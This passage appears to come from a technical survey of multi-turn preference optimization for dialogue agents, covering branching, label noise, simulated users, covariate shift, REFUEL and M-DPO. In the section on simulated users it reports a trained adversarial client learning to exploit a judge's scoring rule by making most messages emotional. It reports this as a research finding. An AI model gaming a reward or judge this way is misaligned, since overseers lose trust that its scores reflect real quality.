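Agentic-DPO avoids this extra work by not continuing the task. At each state in an expert's trajectory, the model proposes four actions. The method discards any that match the expert's action and uses the most probable of the rest as the rejected one. This identifies the specific mistake if the expert's action was better. But the method doesn't check whether the alternative would have worked, so it can reject a sensible clarifying question.

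Chen and Yuille tested the method on the retail tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with it succeeded in 41.4% of tasks, compared with 20.9% after whole-trajectory training. The whole-trajectory result has a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three seeds, so some of those runs did very poorly. With the two smaller models, the gap was only 6 to 7 points. The fine-tuning term may also matter more than the single-turn comparison. On StableToolBench, the smallest model scored 85.3% with the whole-trajectory loss, compared with 72.5% for Agentic-DPO without the fine-tuning term.

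Tang looks for the faulty turn by comparing a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and finding where their actions diverge. The benchmark, τ²-bench, labels individual actions as correct or incorrect, so its labels provide a check on this method. The check removed 57% of the candidate pairs in the retail tasks, because the successful attempt already contained an error or the rejected action was correct. It removed 12% to 26% in the other three domains. Training on the remaining 161 pairs raised the average reward from 0.338 to 0.355, measured on the same tasks that supplied the pairs.

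Performance on the telecom tasks barely improved. In about half of them, the agent looked up one phone line after another until it used up its 50 steps, without attempting a repair. Each lookup may be reasonable by itself, which would leave no single wrong action for the loss to make less likely. Tang suggests fine-tuning on examples that show when to stop gathering information and act.

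## How are preference pairs built by branching from a shared conversation?

Tang's method needs a successful and a failed attempt that happen to diverge at the turn of interest. Developers can also create such pairs deliberately by keeping a dialogue up to some turn, having the model write two or more versions of the next turn, and continuing each version with a simulated user or a tool. A judge or an automatic check scores how each branch ends, and those scores determine which versions of the turn become the preferred and rejected outputs.

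*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) branches the conversation at every turn of a counselling session. The sessions use motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for changing a habit. A 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model plays the therapist, and GPT-3.5 plays patients who smoke or are obese. The therapist model writes several candidate replies, and the conversation continues from each one for five more messages, three from the patient and two from the therapist. GPT-3.5 then scores each branch with two questionnaires. The best and worst candidates form a pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1, and the session continues from the best candidate to the next decision.

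### What a shared history changes

Both candidates respond to the same state, so its normalizing term cancels, exactly as it did for two answers to one prompt. Under the optimal policy,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_1 \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_2 \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_2 \mid s)} = Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)$$

Two independent dialogues share only the opening prompt, so chance variation in any of the user's replies can decide which dialogue is preferred. Branching from a shared conversation, as SDPO does with its restarts, limits this variation to the replies after the split.

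Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *Playpen*, tried both kinds of pair on dialogue games such as Taboo, where one player describes a word without using certain others. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on successful games and then applied DPO. Pairs of whole dialogues gave a score of 32.3 on the games used in training and 19.5 on other games, while pairs of turns with a shared history gave 33.3 and 21.0. The turn pairs also did better with a 70-billion-parameter model, but there were almost nine times as many of them. Both kinds left the models worse than fine-tuning alone, which scored 40.1 and 22.5 with the 8B model. The labels may partly explain this, because Horst and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every turn in a won game as good, which is doubtful when the players had to correct a misunderstanding on the way.

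The advantage disappears if the two replies in a pair come from different branches. Long, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, train a coach on conversation trees. The coach writes three replies, a simulated client answers each in three ways, and the process repeats once from each answer, giving 81 endings. A reply's value is its own score from a language-model judge plus a discounted average of what follows. Long and colleagues describe the compared replies in one place as siblings with the same history and in another as replies at the same level of the tree. The second coach level has 27 replies to nine different histories. If any two replies at that level can be paired, only 27 of the 351 possible pairs share a history. In the rest, a reply could win because the client before it was easier to help.

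### The value of a turn depends on who continues

The formula above contains the Q-value under the optimal policy, but the current model continues the branches. The label therefore measures how good a turn is if the current model finishes the conversation.

Suppose a user reports a broken printer. Suggesting a restart solves the problem half the time. Asking for the error log would let a capable model solve 90% of cases, but the current model misreads logs and solves only 40%, so labels from its own branches will favour the restart. New branches sampled after training can reverse that preference, but only if the model has learned to read logs and still asks for them often enough for the request to appear among the candidates. The policy can therefore settle on suggesting restarts before it learns the better strategy of using the log.

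The length of the continuation also matters. Baruch and colleagues compared five messages of look-ahead with none, where the judge scores the session before the patient answers. Over 96 simulated patients, the average score was 3.45 for the untrained model, 3.78 for the best model without look-ahead and 3.98 for the best with it. The difference between the two trained models is not statistically significant (p = 0.08), although the gain on the questionnaire about the relationship with the therapist is (p = 0.03). Baruch and colleagues also used these same scores to choose each best model from seven rounds of training. Six of the seven models trained with look-ahead scored above the best one trained without it, which is more persuasive, though successive rounds of one training run are not independent evidence.

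### Label noise

One continuation says little about a turn. Suppose that one candidate leads to success 60% of the time and the other 50%, and that each is continued once. Both succeed in 30% of cases and both fail in 20%, so half of the pairs tie. The better turn wins alone in 30% of cases and the worse one in 20%, which means that 40% of the pairs that don't tie have the wrong label. Continuing each candidate several times and comparing the success rates helps, but slowly:

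| Continuations per candidate | Pairs that tie | Wrong labels among the rest | Continuations per usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 4 |
| 5 | 24% | 34% | 13 |
| 20 | 10% | 24% | 45 |
| 100 | 2% | 7% | 204 |

With about 200 continuations, a developer can produce either one fairly reliable label or about 50 unreliable ones from different conversations. If those conversations pose much the same choice, the majority label among the 50 will be correct about as often as the single reliable one, and the model trains on more varied conversations. If each conversation poses a different choice, the model has only one unreliable label for each and may memorize the errors.

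Using more continuations per candidate makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes DPO exaggerate the difference between the turns more. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, $\beta = 0.1$, and the reference policy gives the two turns equal probability, the ten-point difference in success justifies choosing the better turn 73% of the time. DPO fits the share of comparisons that each turn wins, so labels from single continuations train the policy to choose the better turn 98% of the time. With 100 continuations per candidate, the better turn wins 93% of the comparisons, and the policy would choose it practically always. The difference in success is still ten points, but a preference label doesn't include the size of the difference. The regression of Gao and colleagues avoids this exaggeration by fitting the difference in scores.

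*FastMCTS* (2025) is a method for generating solutions to mathematics problems. When the branches after a step contain both correct and incorrect results but each has run only once, there is too little evidence to judge single steps, so the method compares whole continuations. It marks a single step as bad only if several continuations from it have all failed. Even this rule can be unfair, since a step that leads to success 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row.

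Extra continuations can't correct a judge that is wrong about what a good ending looks like. Long and colleagues gave 80 of their pairs to a trained practitioner of motivational interviewing, who agreed with the judge on 62. These pairs had the largest score gaps, so agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower. Among the selected pairs, agreement was 90% for those from the third round of training and 65% for those from the ninth. Long and colleagues suspect that the coach's mistakes had become subtler by then, leaving the judge with less evidence.

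### Choosing where to branch

Branching at every turn and keeping every branch soon takes too much compute. In *Conversation Forests* (Savage, 2025), a doctor model asks a simulated patient two questions, with four versions of each, which gives 16 finished conversations per case. GPT-4o makes a diagnosis from each conversation, and another instance of GPT-4o grades the diagnosis. Each version of the first question is scored by the average grade of the four conversations that follow from it. Training uses an adaptation of GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that reinforces outputs scoring above their group's average. As in a DPO pair, each version of the second question is compared only with others that share its history. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a formal link between this kind of tree-based training and step-level DPO for tasks that end in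 either success or failure.

Branching raised Llama-3.1-8B's diagnostic accuracy from 45.1% to 49.2%, while training on unbranched conversations raised it to 45.4%. For a Mistral model of the same size, branching raised accuracy from 45.5% to 48.8%, while unbranched training lowered it to 36.2%. Savage generated 20 questions per case for both methods, but these made up 16 graded conversations with branching and ten without, so part of the gain may come from the extra grades. The Llama model trained with branching also asked more open questions, such as whether the patient had noticed any other symptoms.

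Medical interviews often run longer than two questions, and four-way branching over ten turns would produce more than a million endings. If the developer plays each candidate to the end once and continues only from the best one at each turn, ten turns take 220 model outputs. Looking only two further model turns ahead cuts that to about 110. *BranPO* (2026) reduces sampling differently, by generating one long history for an agent task and sampling only different endings to it, which concentrates the comparisons on late turns. *ATPO* (2026), a later tree method for medical dialogue, describes a robust algorithm for real consultations as an open problem.

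Branching at only a few turns takes less compute. Choosing them at random covers the whole conversation, and Long and colleagues vary the branching point to include both early and late decisions. But many turns hardly affect the outcome. Suppose only one turn in ten does, and dialogues succeed about half the time. At the other nine, single continuations of the two replies will still have different outcomes about half the time by chance, so about nine tenths of the labels left after removing ties would be random. Requiring a minimum score difference doesn't filter them out, because a success and a failure already differ by the maximum amount.

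A language model can pick the turns instead, as GPT-4o does when it looks for the faulty turn in Kong and colleagues' data. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) applies the idea to testing agents, on the grounds that greetings and identity checks rarely influence later decisions. The search can miss turns that the model doesn't recognize as important. For example, a model that looks for errors may overlook a harmless turn where the assistant could have asked a clarifying question.

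Monte Carlo tree search chooses where to branch as it runs, starting each new continuation from a branch that has done well so far or has rarely been tried. This finds good endings with fewer attempts, but it leaves few continuations for the neglected branches, which supply many of the rejected turns. The balanced trees of Long and colleagues give every sibling the same number of continuations, so more of them come from poor branches.

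### Pairs without any continuation

General-purpose chat models are usually trained on multi-turn pairs that take less work to build. *EngGPT2* (2026) turns a conversation with $n$ assistant messages into $n$ preference samples, each containing the history up to one of those messages. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model write the two candidate replies. Both replies follow the same history, but the conversation stops there, so the label can only reflect the quality of the reply itself.

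In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) also build conversations without a user who reacts to the replies. They start from an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a hiking packing list. GPT-4.1 writes related questions or paraphrases of the prompt, each independently of the others, and these become the earlier user messages in a conversation that ends with the original prompt. Each conversation has two to eight user messages. A stronger model, such as GPT-4.1, writes the preferred reply, and a weaker one, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, writes the rejected reply.

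The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), an open family of language models, had already described adding synthetic conversations to its preference data. Graf and colleagues measured the effect of these additions on the 7-billion-parameter version. Their test compares a model's last reply in a conversation with a single-turn answer to the same request, written either by GPT-4 or by the model itself. A win rate of 50% against its own answer would mean that the conversation did not make the model's reply worse.

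| Preference data | Wins against GPT-4's answer | Wins against its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn only | 37.4 | 35.0 |
| + 10,000 stacked conversations | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| + 10,000 stacked and self-talk | 38.7 | 40.9 |
| + 20,000 stacked and self-talk | 43.4 | 44.2 |

Mixing in self-talk conversations, where a language model plays the user and reacts to the replies, made almost no difference at equal dataset size, so having the user react gave no measurable benefit here. The 10,000 conversations made up less than 5% of the preference data, and scores for general knowledge and instruction-following barely changed. Fine-tuning on 10,000 stacked conversations raised the win rate against the model's own answer by more, from 30.1% to 42.9%, but lowered the knowledge score from 66.7 to 61.4.

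The test conversations, like the training data, consist of self-contained questions on one topic, which probably favours the method. Conversations in which users change their minds or reveal something new would be a harder test. Because no user message in stacked data depends on the assistant's earlier replies, a model can learn from it to answer well despite a long history, but not to ask a question now so that it can give a better answer later.

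### How realistic are simulated users?

Strategies of that kind require someone to respond, and the label depends on the response. If the simulated user agrees to everything, pushy suggestions always succeed, so training will favour them.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, found that language models merely prompted to play users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, were unrealistically compliant and exposed far fewer of the chatbot's faults than real users did. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 160,000 real sessions and then improved it by branching. A second model, the discriminator, estimates after each user message the probability $p_t$ that the session is real. The message's score is the change it causes in the log-odds:

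$$r_t = \log \frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log \frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

The simulator writes eight alternatives for the two messages with the lowest scores, and DPO trains it to prefer the most realistic one. A new discriminator then learns to detect the improved simulator, and the cycle repeats.

To test the simulators, Zhu and colleagues compared how often each of 14 versions of the chatbot made mistakes with simulated and with real users. The correlation was 0.63 for the Llama model without any training, no better after fine-tuning (0.53), and 0.82 after two cycles. With 14 data points, the 95% interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.5 to 0.94. When team members tried to pick the real session out of a pair, they were right 67% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 55% after three cycles, which is close to chance. The simulators have so far been used to evaluate chatbots, and Zhu and colleagues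 leave their use in training for later work.

DPO can also train simulated users for other goals. *SimAI* (2026) describes a simulator trained on about 6,900 preference pairs that favour conversations fitting a given psychological profile. Long and colleagues train a difficult client by reversing the coach's preferences, so that the client learns to say whatever leads to worse coaching. After 12 rounds of co-training, the coach scored 4.25 out of 5 against a hard client, while a coach trained with a fixed client levelled off at about 3.1. However, the hard client came from the eighth round of that co-training, so the first coach had already practised on very similar clients.

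That client had also learned to exploit a weakness in the scoring. The judge's rules cap two of the three coaching scores when the client is upset, however skilful the reply. The share of emotional client messages rose from 13.5% at the start to 82.5% in the eighth round. Real clients have no reason to behave this way, and the training has no equivalent of DIAL's discriminator to keep the simulated clients realistic.

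## What goes wrong when the model must continue conversations it has shaped itself?

Even if the user were perfectly realistic, a second mismatch would remain, the covariate shift mentioned at the start. In most preference data, another model wrote the assistant's earlier turns, but in use the model continues dialogues in which its own earlier replies have influenced what the user says.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance at each turn of staying in the kind of state that its training data cover. Then about 60% of ten-turn dialogues and 36% of twenty-turn dialogues stay in familiar states throughout. If the model never returns after leaving them, it spends an average of 2.4 turns out of ten in unfamiliar states, or 7.8 out of twenty, so doubling the length more than triples the number of unfamiliar turns. If it always recovers after one turn, the averages are about 0.5 and 1.

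### What training on the model's own states can guarantee

Researchers in imitation learning worked out this compounding of errors before large language models existed. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the number of turns. Their bound applies to a learner that copies an expert and makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set it beside a bound for a learner with the same error rate in the states that it visits itself. With $H$ turns, each costing between 0 and 1, the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

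$$H^2 \varepsilon \;\text{ (error measured in the expert's states)}, \qquad u H \varepsilon \;\text{ (error measured in the learner's own states)}$$

The number $u$ is the most that one wrong choice can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few turns, $u$ stays small however long the task is, and the total added cost grows only in proportion to $H$. If mistakes can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the second bound is no better than the first.

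To get the better bound, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner attempts the task, the expert records what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. The cycle then repeats. The number of rounds required for the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to $uH$.

Many dialogues are judged only once, at the end. If failure counts as a loss of 1 and nothing else adds to the loss, the first bound improves to $H\varepsilon$, because the learner can do worse than the expert only if it makes a mistake. The second bound is still $uH\varepsilon$, but $u$ is now at most 1. Training on the model's own histories therefore improves the guarantee only when mistakes can be repaired. With ten turns and a 5% error rate, the model's success rate is at most 50 percentage points below the expert's if any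 mistake is fatal, and at most 10 points below if a mistake lowers the expert's chance of success by no more than 20 points.

These bounds assume an expert who shows the right choice, but preference data only show which of the recorded choices was preferred. Shi and colleagues argue that DPO reduces compounding errors compared with imitation. Their rejected trajectories come from the fine-tuned model, so the loss covers histories that follow the model's own mistakes. But the loss makes the model's turns in those histories less likely without providing a better turn from the same state, so the model gets no example of how to recover.

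### Do a model's own replies lead it astray?

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compares the histories of an expert agent with those of a student trained to imitate it. The paper converts each history into a numerical representation and measures the distance between the two distributions at each turn. The distance dips slightly until about turn 10, rises sharply until turn 30, and then keeps rising more slowly. This confirms that the histories drift apart, but it doesn't show that the student's histories are worse.

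In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's earlier replies make its final answer worse. They took conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. Across five models and six kinds of task, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller set of 264 conversations, it rose by 0.069. It rose by almost as much, 0.068, when they repeated the placeholder to match the length of the original replies, so the gain doesn't come from having a shorter context.

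Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. More than half of the replacements made no difference, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result. That percentage overstates how often a single reply caused the poor result. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, and the conversations had been selected for poor results, so some would probably have improved after any change to the text.

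Earlier assistant replies can also help a model. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compares conversations that a model generates itself with fixed conversations written by GPT-5.5. When the task depended on an easily overlooked constraint, the fixed histories helped because the assistant's replies restated it, and removing those replies removed the benefit. In another type of task, the main problem was contamination from the model's own intermediate replies. Preference data with polished histories could therefore teach a model to rely on reminders that it wouldn't write itself.

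One remedy is to keep the flawed history and supply a better continuation. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) builds DPO pairs this way as a baseline for its own reinforcement learning method. The rejected reply is the model's wrong answer at the end of a multi-turn conversation, and the preferred reply is a correct answer produced when the same problem is asked in a single message. Both are placed after the same multi-turn history, so the preferred reply shows how the model could have recovered. But the method requires a correct answer that makes sense at that point in the conversation, which is easier to obtain for school mathematics than for advice.

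### How REFUEL generates and uses its own histories

Gao and colleagues address covariate shift by having the current model generate both the history and the replies. Their method is called REFUEL, for "regressing the relative future". Each training example takes four steps:

1. Choose a conversation length $H$ between one and five turns, and a turn $h$ within it, both at random.
2. Let the current model, $\pi_t$, talk to a simulated user for $H$ turns.
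3. Return to the state before turn $h$, have the model write another reply, and continue that version to turn $H$ as well.
4. Score both complete conversations with a reward model.

For replies $a$ and $a'$ and complete conversations $\tau$ and $\tau'$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REFUEL}} = \left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(a \mid s_h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a' \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(a' \mid s_h)} - \big(r(\tau) - r(\tau')\big)\right)^2$$

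averaged over the examples. (Gao and colleagues write $1/\eta$ for $\beta$.) After training, the new model generates the next round of data.

The derivation starts from the best policy for turn $h$ if $\pi_t$ writes all the later turns. That policy equals $\pi_t(a \mid s_h)$ times $e^{Q(s_h,a)/\beta}$, divided by a normalizing term $Z(s_h)$, where $Q$ is the average final reward when $\pi_t$ continues after $a$. Both replies share the state $s_h$, so $Z(s_h)$ cancels as before, leaving the difference between two Q-values. The difference between the final rewards equals this difference on average.

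In the safe-or-risky example, one round of this regression gives the correct 73%, unlike the DPO loss. But REFUEL changes its reference policy each round. The second round starts from 73% and adds the average reward difference of 1 to the log-odds again, so the model takes the risk 88% of the time, and 95% after a third round. Three rounds with $\beta = 1$ have the same effect here as one round with $\beta = 1/3$.

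Each additional round weakens the penalty for departing from the original model. In one later experiment, Gao and colleagues counteract this by subtracting an extra penalty from the reward, based on how far the model has moved from the original.

### What the guarantee assumes

Gao and colleagues compare the trained model with another policy, $\pi^\circ$, which need not be optimal. Their theorem assumes that the regression is accurate on average, with a squared error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$ on the current model's own conversations. It also assumes that those conversations cover what $\pi^\circ$ would do. Two numbers measure coverage: $C_s$ is the largest factor by which $\pi^\circ$ reaches any state more often than the current model, and $C_a$ is the same factor for a reply within a state. With $J$ for the expected reward, at least one of the policies from $N$ rounds then satisfies

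$$J(\pi^\circ) - J(\pi_t) \le O\left(\frac{H}{\sqrt{N}} + H\sqrt{C_s\, C_a\, \varepsilon_{\text{fit}}}\right)$$

Coverage is a demanding assumption for strategies that span several turns. Suppose a strategy requires three unusual replies in a row, each of which the current model would choose 10% of the time. A policy that always follows the strategy reaches the third turn of the strategy 100 times as often as the current model and is ten times as likely to give the right reply there. The product is 1,000, so $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}}$ gets $\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 32$ times as much weight. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this type can't explore strategically and shouldn't be expected to match the best possible policy.

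The first term hides a large constant. The proof starts from a policy that chooses at random among all possible replies, so the constant includes the square root of the logarithm of the number of replies. For replies of up to 1,024 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000, that logarithm is about 12,000. Gao and colleagues ran two rounds, after which the bound is still far larger than any gap in reward that could occur. Starting from a trained model that already resembles $\pi^\circ$ would make the constant much smaller, but the theorem is still better evidence for the design of the loss than for the performance of a particular model.

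### Does using the model's own histories improve its conversations?

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's conversations with those of the original 8B model on 500 test prompts.

The baselines extend three single-turn methods: DPO, RLOO (a reinforcement learning method without a value model) and REBEL, which also fits reward differences with a squared error. The versions of each method differ in where the training data comes from. "Offline" versions take both the history and the replies from the dataset. "Mixed" versions take the history from the dataset but have the current model write the replies, and "online" versions have the model generate both. Some baselines train only on the last turn, while others train on all turns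 by continuing the conversation from each reply until it ends. The table gives percentage win rates against the untrained model and omits the RLOO versions, which averaged between 44.3 and 50.2.

| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn, offline | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO, last turn, mixed | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
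| DPO, last turn, online | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO, all turns, mixed | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| REBEL, last turn, online | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, all turns, mixed | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Offline DPO left the model worse than it was before training. Letting the model write its own final replies raised DPO's average by 5.9 points, and letting it generate the conversation history as well added another 2.0. With REBEL, the same two changes added 4.8 and 2.7 points. For both methods, most of the improvement over offline training therefore came from the model writing its own final replies, which is also possible in single-turn training. With RLOO, the model's own replies lowered the average by 2.1 points, and its own histories then raised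 it by 3.7.

REBEL and REFUEL use the same kind of loss, so they allow a cleaner comparison. Last-turn REBEL averaged 51.5 with histories from the dataset. Either switching to the model's own histories or training on all turns raised the average to 54.2. Doing both, as REFUEL does, gave 56.3 after one round. Each change added 2 to 3 points, with or without the other.

The scores by turn are consistent with compounding errors. All-turn DPO on dataset histories fell from 57.4 in the first turn to 49.2 in the fifth, while REFUEL rose from 55.2 to 58.6. REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model did better than Llama-3.1-70B in the fourth and fifth turns, although the larger model had a higher average, at 61.2.

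However, the mix of conversation lengths in the training data also differed between methods. One-turn dialogues made up 77% of the data for offline training and 54% for mixed training, while five-turn dialogues made up only about 1% and 3%. For REFUEL and the online baselines, each length made up about 20%. A model trained on so few five-turn dialogues may do badly at the fifth turn regardless of who wrote the first four. Resampling the dataset to equalize the lengths would have separated the two explanations.

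A second experiment avoids this problem, because the user's questions come from recorded dialogues and the dataset sets the lengths. On UltraInteract, last-turn REBEL won 70.4% of comparisons when trained on the recorded histories and 73.4% when trained on the model's own, while REFUEL won 79.6%. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the figures were 79.6%, 80.2% and 82.8%. Using the model's own histories helped about as much as in the first experiment on UltraInteract, but less on Helpful and Harmless. However, the users in this experiment ask the same next question whatever the assistant says, which removes one source of covariate shift. All-turn REBEL on recorded histories won only 34.4% on UltraInteract. The recorded histories alone can't easily explain this low win rate, since last-turn REBEL performed much better with them.

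With 500 test prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 2.2 points, and it can reach 3.2 for the difference between two. REFUEL's 11-point lead over offline DPO is well beyond that error, but its rise between the first and fifth turns isn't. The simulated user was also narrow, because its prompt called for the user's next question and did little to elicit objections or missing information.

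GPT-4's preference for an answer also doesn't mean that the answer is correct. Gao and colleagues present a dialogue about tiling a floor to show that REFUEL avoids repeating earlier calculations, but in it the trained model converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm instead of 777 cm.

### A more recent test, with less obliging users

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, measured final results instead of a judge's preferences. They trained Gemma-3-4B to discuss mathematics problems and to edit documents with a user. All the methods in the table except offline DPO use GRPO, the online method described earlier. BLEU measures how closely the final document matches a target text.

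| Training | Histories | Mathematics, % correct | Editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| DPO | fixed | 82.3 | 33.1 |
| GRPO | fixed | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| GRPO | own, with a prompted user | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| GRPO | own, with a fine-tuned user | 91.5 | 34.6 |

On mathematics, self-generated histories improved accuracy by 4.3 points with a prompted user, though the standard deviation over three runs was 3.4. Offline DPO did not improve accuracy, but it used a different training algorithm as well as different histories.

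On the editing task, training with the prompted simulated user left the model worse than it was before training. Wang and colleagues blame simulated users that accept faulty work or reveal the answer too early. The reward compared the final document with the target, so the model couldn't have earned it through the user's approval alone, but it could have by using revealed answers. A model that learns to wait for those answers will struggle with a user who doesn't provide any.

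Fine-tuning the simulated user removed the loss. Wang and colleagues describe this as aligning the simulator with human behaviour, but they trained it on conversations in which a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user. The result supports using a better simulator, but it doesn't show how well the trained model would do with people.

Their theory treats the two mismatches alike. If $\varepsilon_i$ measures how much the trained policy differs from the one that wrote the data at turn $i$, counting from 0, then

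$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{data}})| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\, \varepsilon_i$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a turn. The same bound holds for the difference between real and simulated users, with the simulator's error at each turn in place of $\varepsilon_i$. If the error is the same at every turn, the sum grows with the square of the length.

The bound does not fully support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that training on fixed histories makes errors compound quadratically. It limits how far the two policies' rewards can differ in either direction, so it allows large improvements as well as large losses. Their experiments also gave a reward only at the end, which removes the factor $H - i$, so the bound grows only linearly if the error per turn is constant.

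### How many rounds of fresh data are enough?

REFUEL averaged 56.3 after its first round and 56.6 after its second, so nearly all of the measured gain came from one batch of about 64,000 fresh conversations. Lanchantin and colleagues found something similar in single-turn training, where updating the answer-generating model occasionally worked about as well as updating it constantly. For short dialogues, a developer can probably get most of the benefit without generating new data throughout training.

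Longer tasks may need more rounds of training, because the data become outdated faster. Suppose one round changes the model's choice in 5% of turns. The model would still make the same choice at every turn in about 77% of five-turn conversations from before the round, but in only about 8% of fifty-turn task attempts.

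## How well does it work for mathematics with a code interpreter?

Mathematics with a code interpreter suits multi-turn DPO unusually well because attempts take only a few turns and a program can check the final answer. The same code also normally produces the same output, so the trajectory-level loss is valid here.

### Solving a problem with code

In *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model that reasoned only in text had to count the three-letter words that use only the letters A to E, can repeat letters, and contain both A and B. It first answered 38. A model with a code interpreter can write a loop that checks all 125 possible words and counts those with both letters. The interpreter returns the correct count, 24, and the model gives that answer in its next turn. Researchers call this alternation of text and code tool-integrated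 reasoning.

In the M-DPO experiments, Xiong and colleagues rerun all the code from earlier turns whenever the model writes a new piece, and return only the output or error message of the newest piece. The history therefore determines the observation, except when, for example, the code draws random numbers without a fixed seed.

### Training in three rounds

Xiong and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on up to 510,000 solutions with code, written by the open model Mixtral-8x7B. The problems came from the training sets of GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics). For preference training they used 60,000 problems, including many variations on those same training problems, and split them into three sets, one for each round. A round has five steps:

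1. The model attempts each problem 30 times, with at most six turns per attempt. The newest model makes 20 of the attempts and the previous round's model makes 10.
2. A program sorts the attempts by whether the final answer is correct.
3. A filter removes correct attempts in which the last piece of code failed and the model gave the right answer anyway, since it had probably memorized the answer.
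4. One random correct attempt and one random incorrect attempt at the same problem form a pair.
5. The model trains on the pairs with the M-DPO loss, which masks the interpreter's output.

The resulting model becomes the reference policy for the next round. Each round produces about 600,000 attempts, but training uses only 15,000 to 20,000 pairs of them. The main experiment takes 24 to 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, with a second machine of the same size for generating data and testing.

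### M-KTO, which needs no pairs

The same paper adapts KTO to several turns. M-KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each attempt. With $A_\theta(\tau)$ again for the scaled log-ratios summed over the model's turns, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{M-KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big(\lambda_\tau - v(\tau)\big), \qquad v(\tau) = \begin{cases} \lambda_+\, \sigma\big(A_\theta(\tau) - z\big) & \text{if } \tau \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_-\, \sigma\big(z - A_\theta(\tau)\big) & \text{if } \tau \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

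$$z = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim \pi_\theta}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\Big)$$

The weight $\lambda_\tau$ is $\lambda_+$ for a good attempt and $\lambda_-$ for a bad one, and both were 1 in the experiments. The baseline $z$ is the average of $A_\theta$ over attempts that the current model generates. Training therefore pushes good attempts above this average and bad ones below it. (The printed formula multiplies the log-ratios by $\beta$ twice, which looks like a slip.)

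M-DPO and M-KTO respond differently to labels that contradict the model. If the model ranks a pair the wrong way round by a margin of 4, the factor in M-DPO's gradient is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. For a good attempt that lies 4 below the baseline, the corresponding factor in M-KTO is only 0.018, compared with 0.25 for an attempt at the baseline. Attempts whose labels strongly contradict the model therefore have little effect on M-KTO training. This limits the damage from wrong labels, such as a "good" label on an attempt that reached the correct answer by faulty reasoning, but it also slows learning from correct labels that contradict the model.

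M-KTO doesn't need pairs of correct and incorrect attempts, so it could in principle learn from problems that the model never solves. The experiments don't appear to test this, because M-KTO received one correct and one incorrect attempt per problem, as M-DPO did.

### Results on GSM8K and MATH

Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, then on MATH. Rejection sampling again means further fine-tuning on correct attempts only. The "unmasked" versions include the interpreter's output in the loss.

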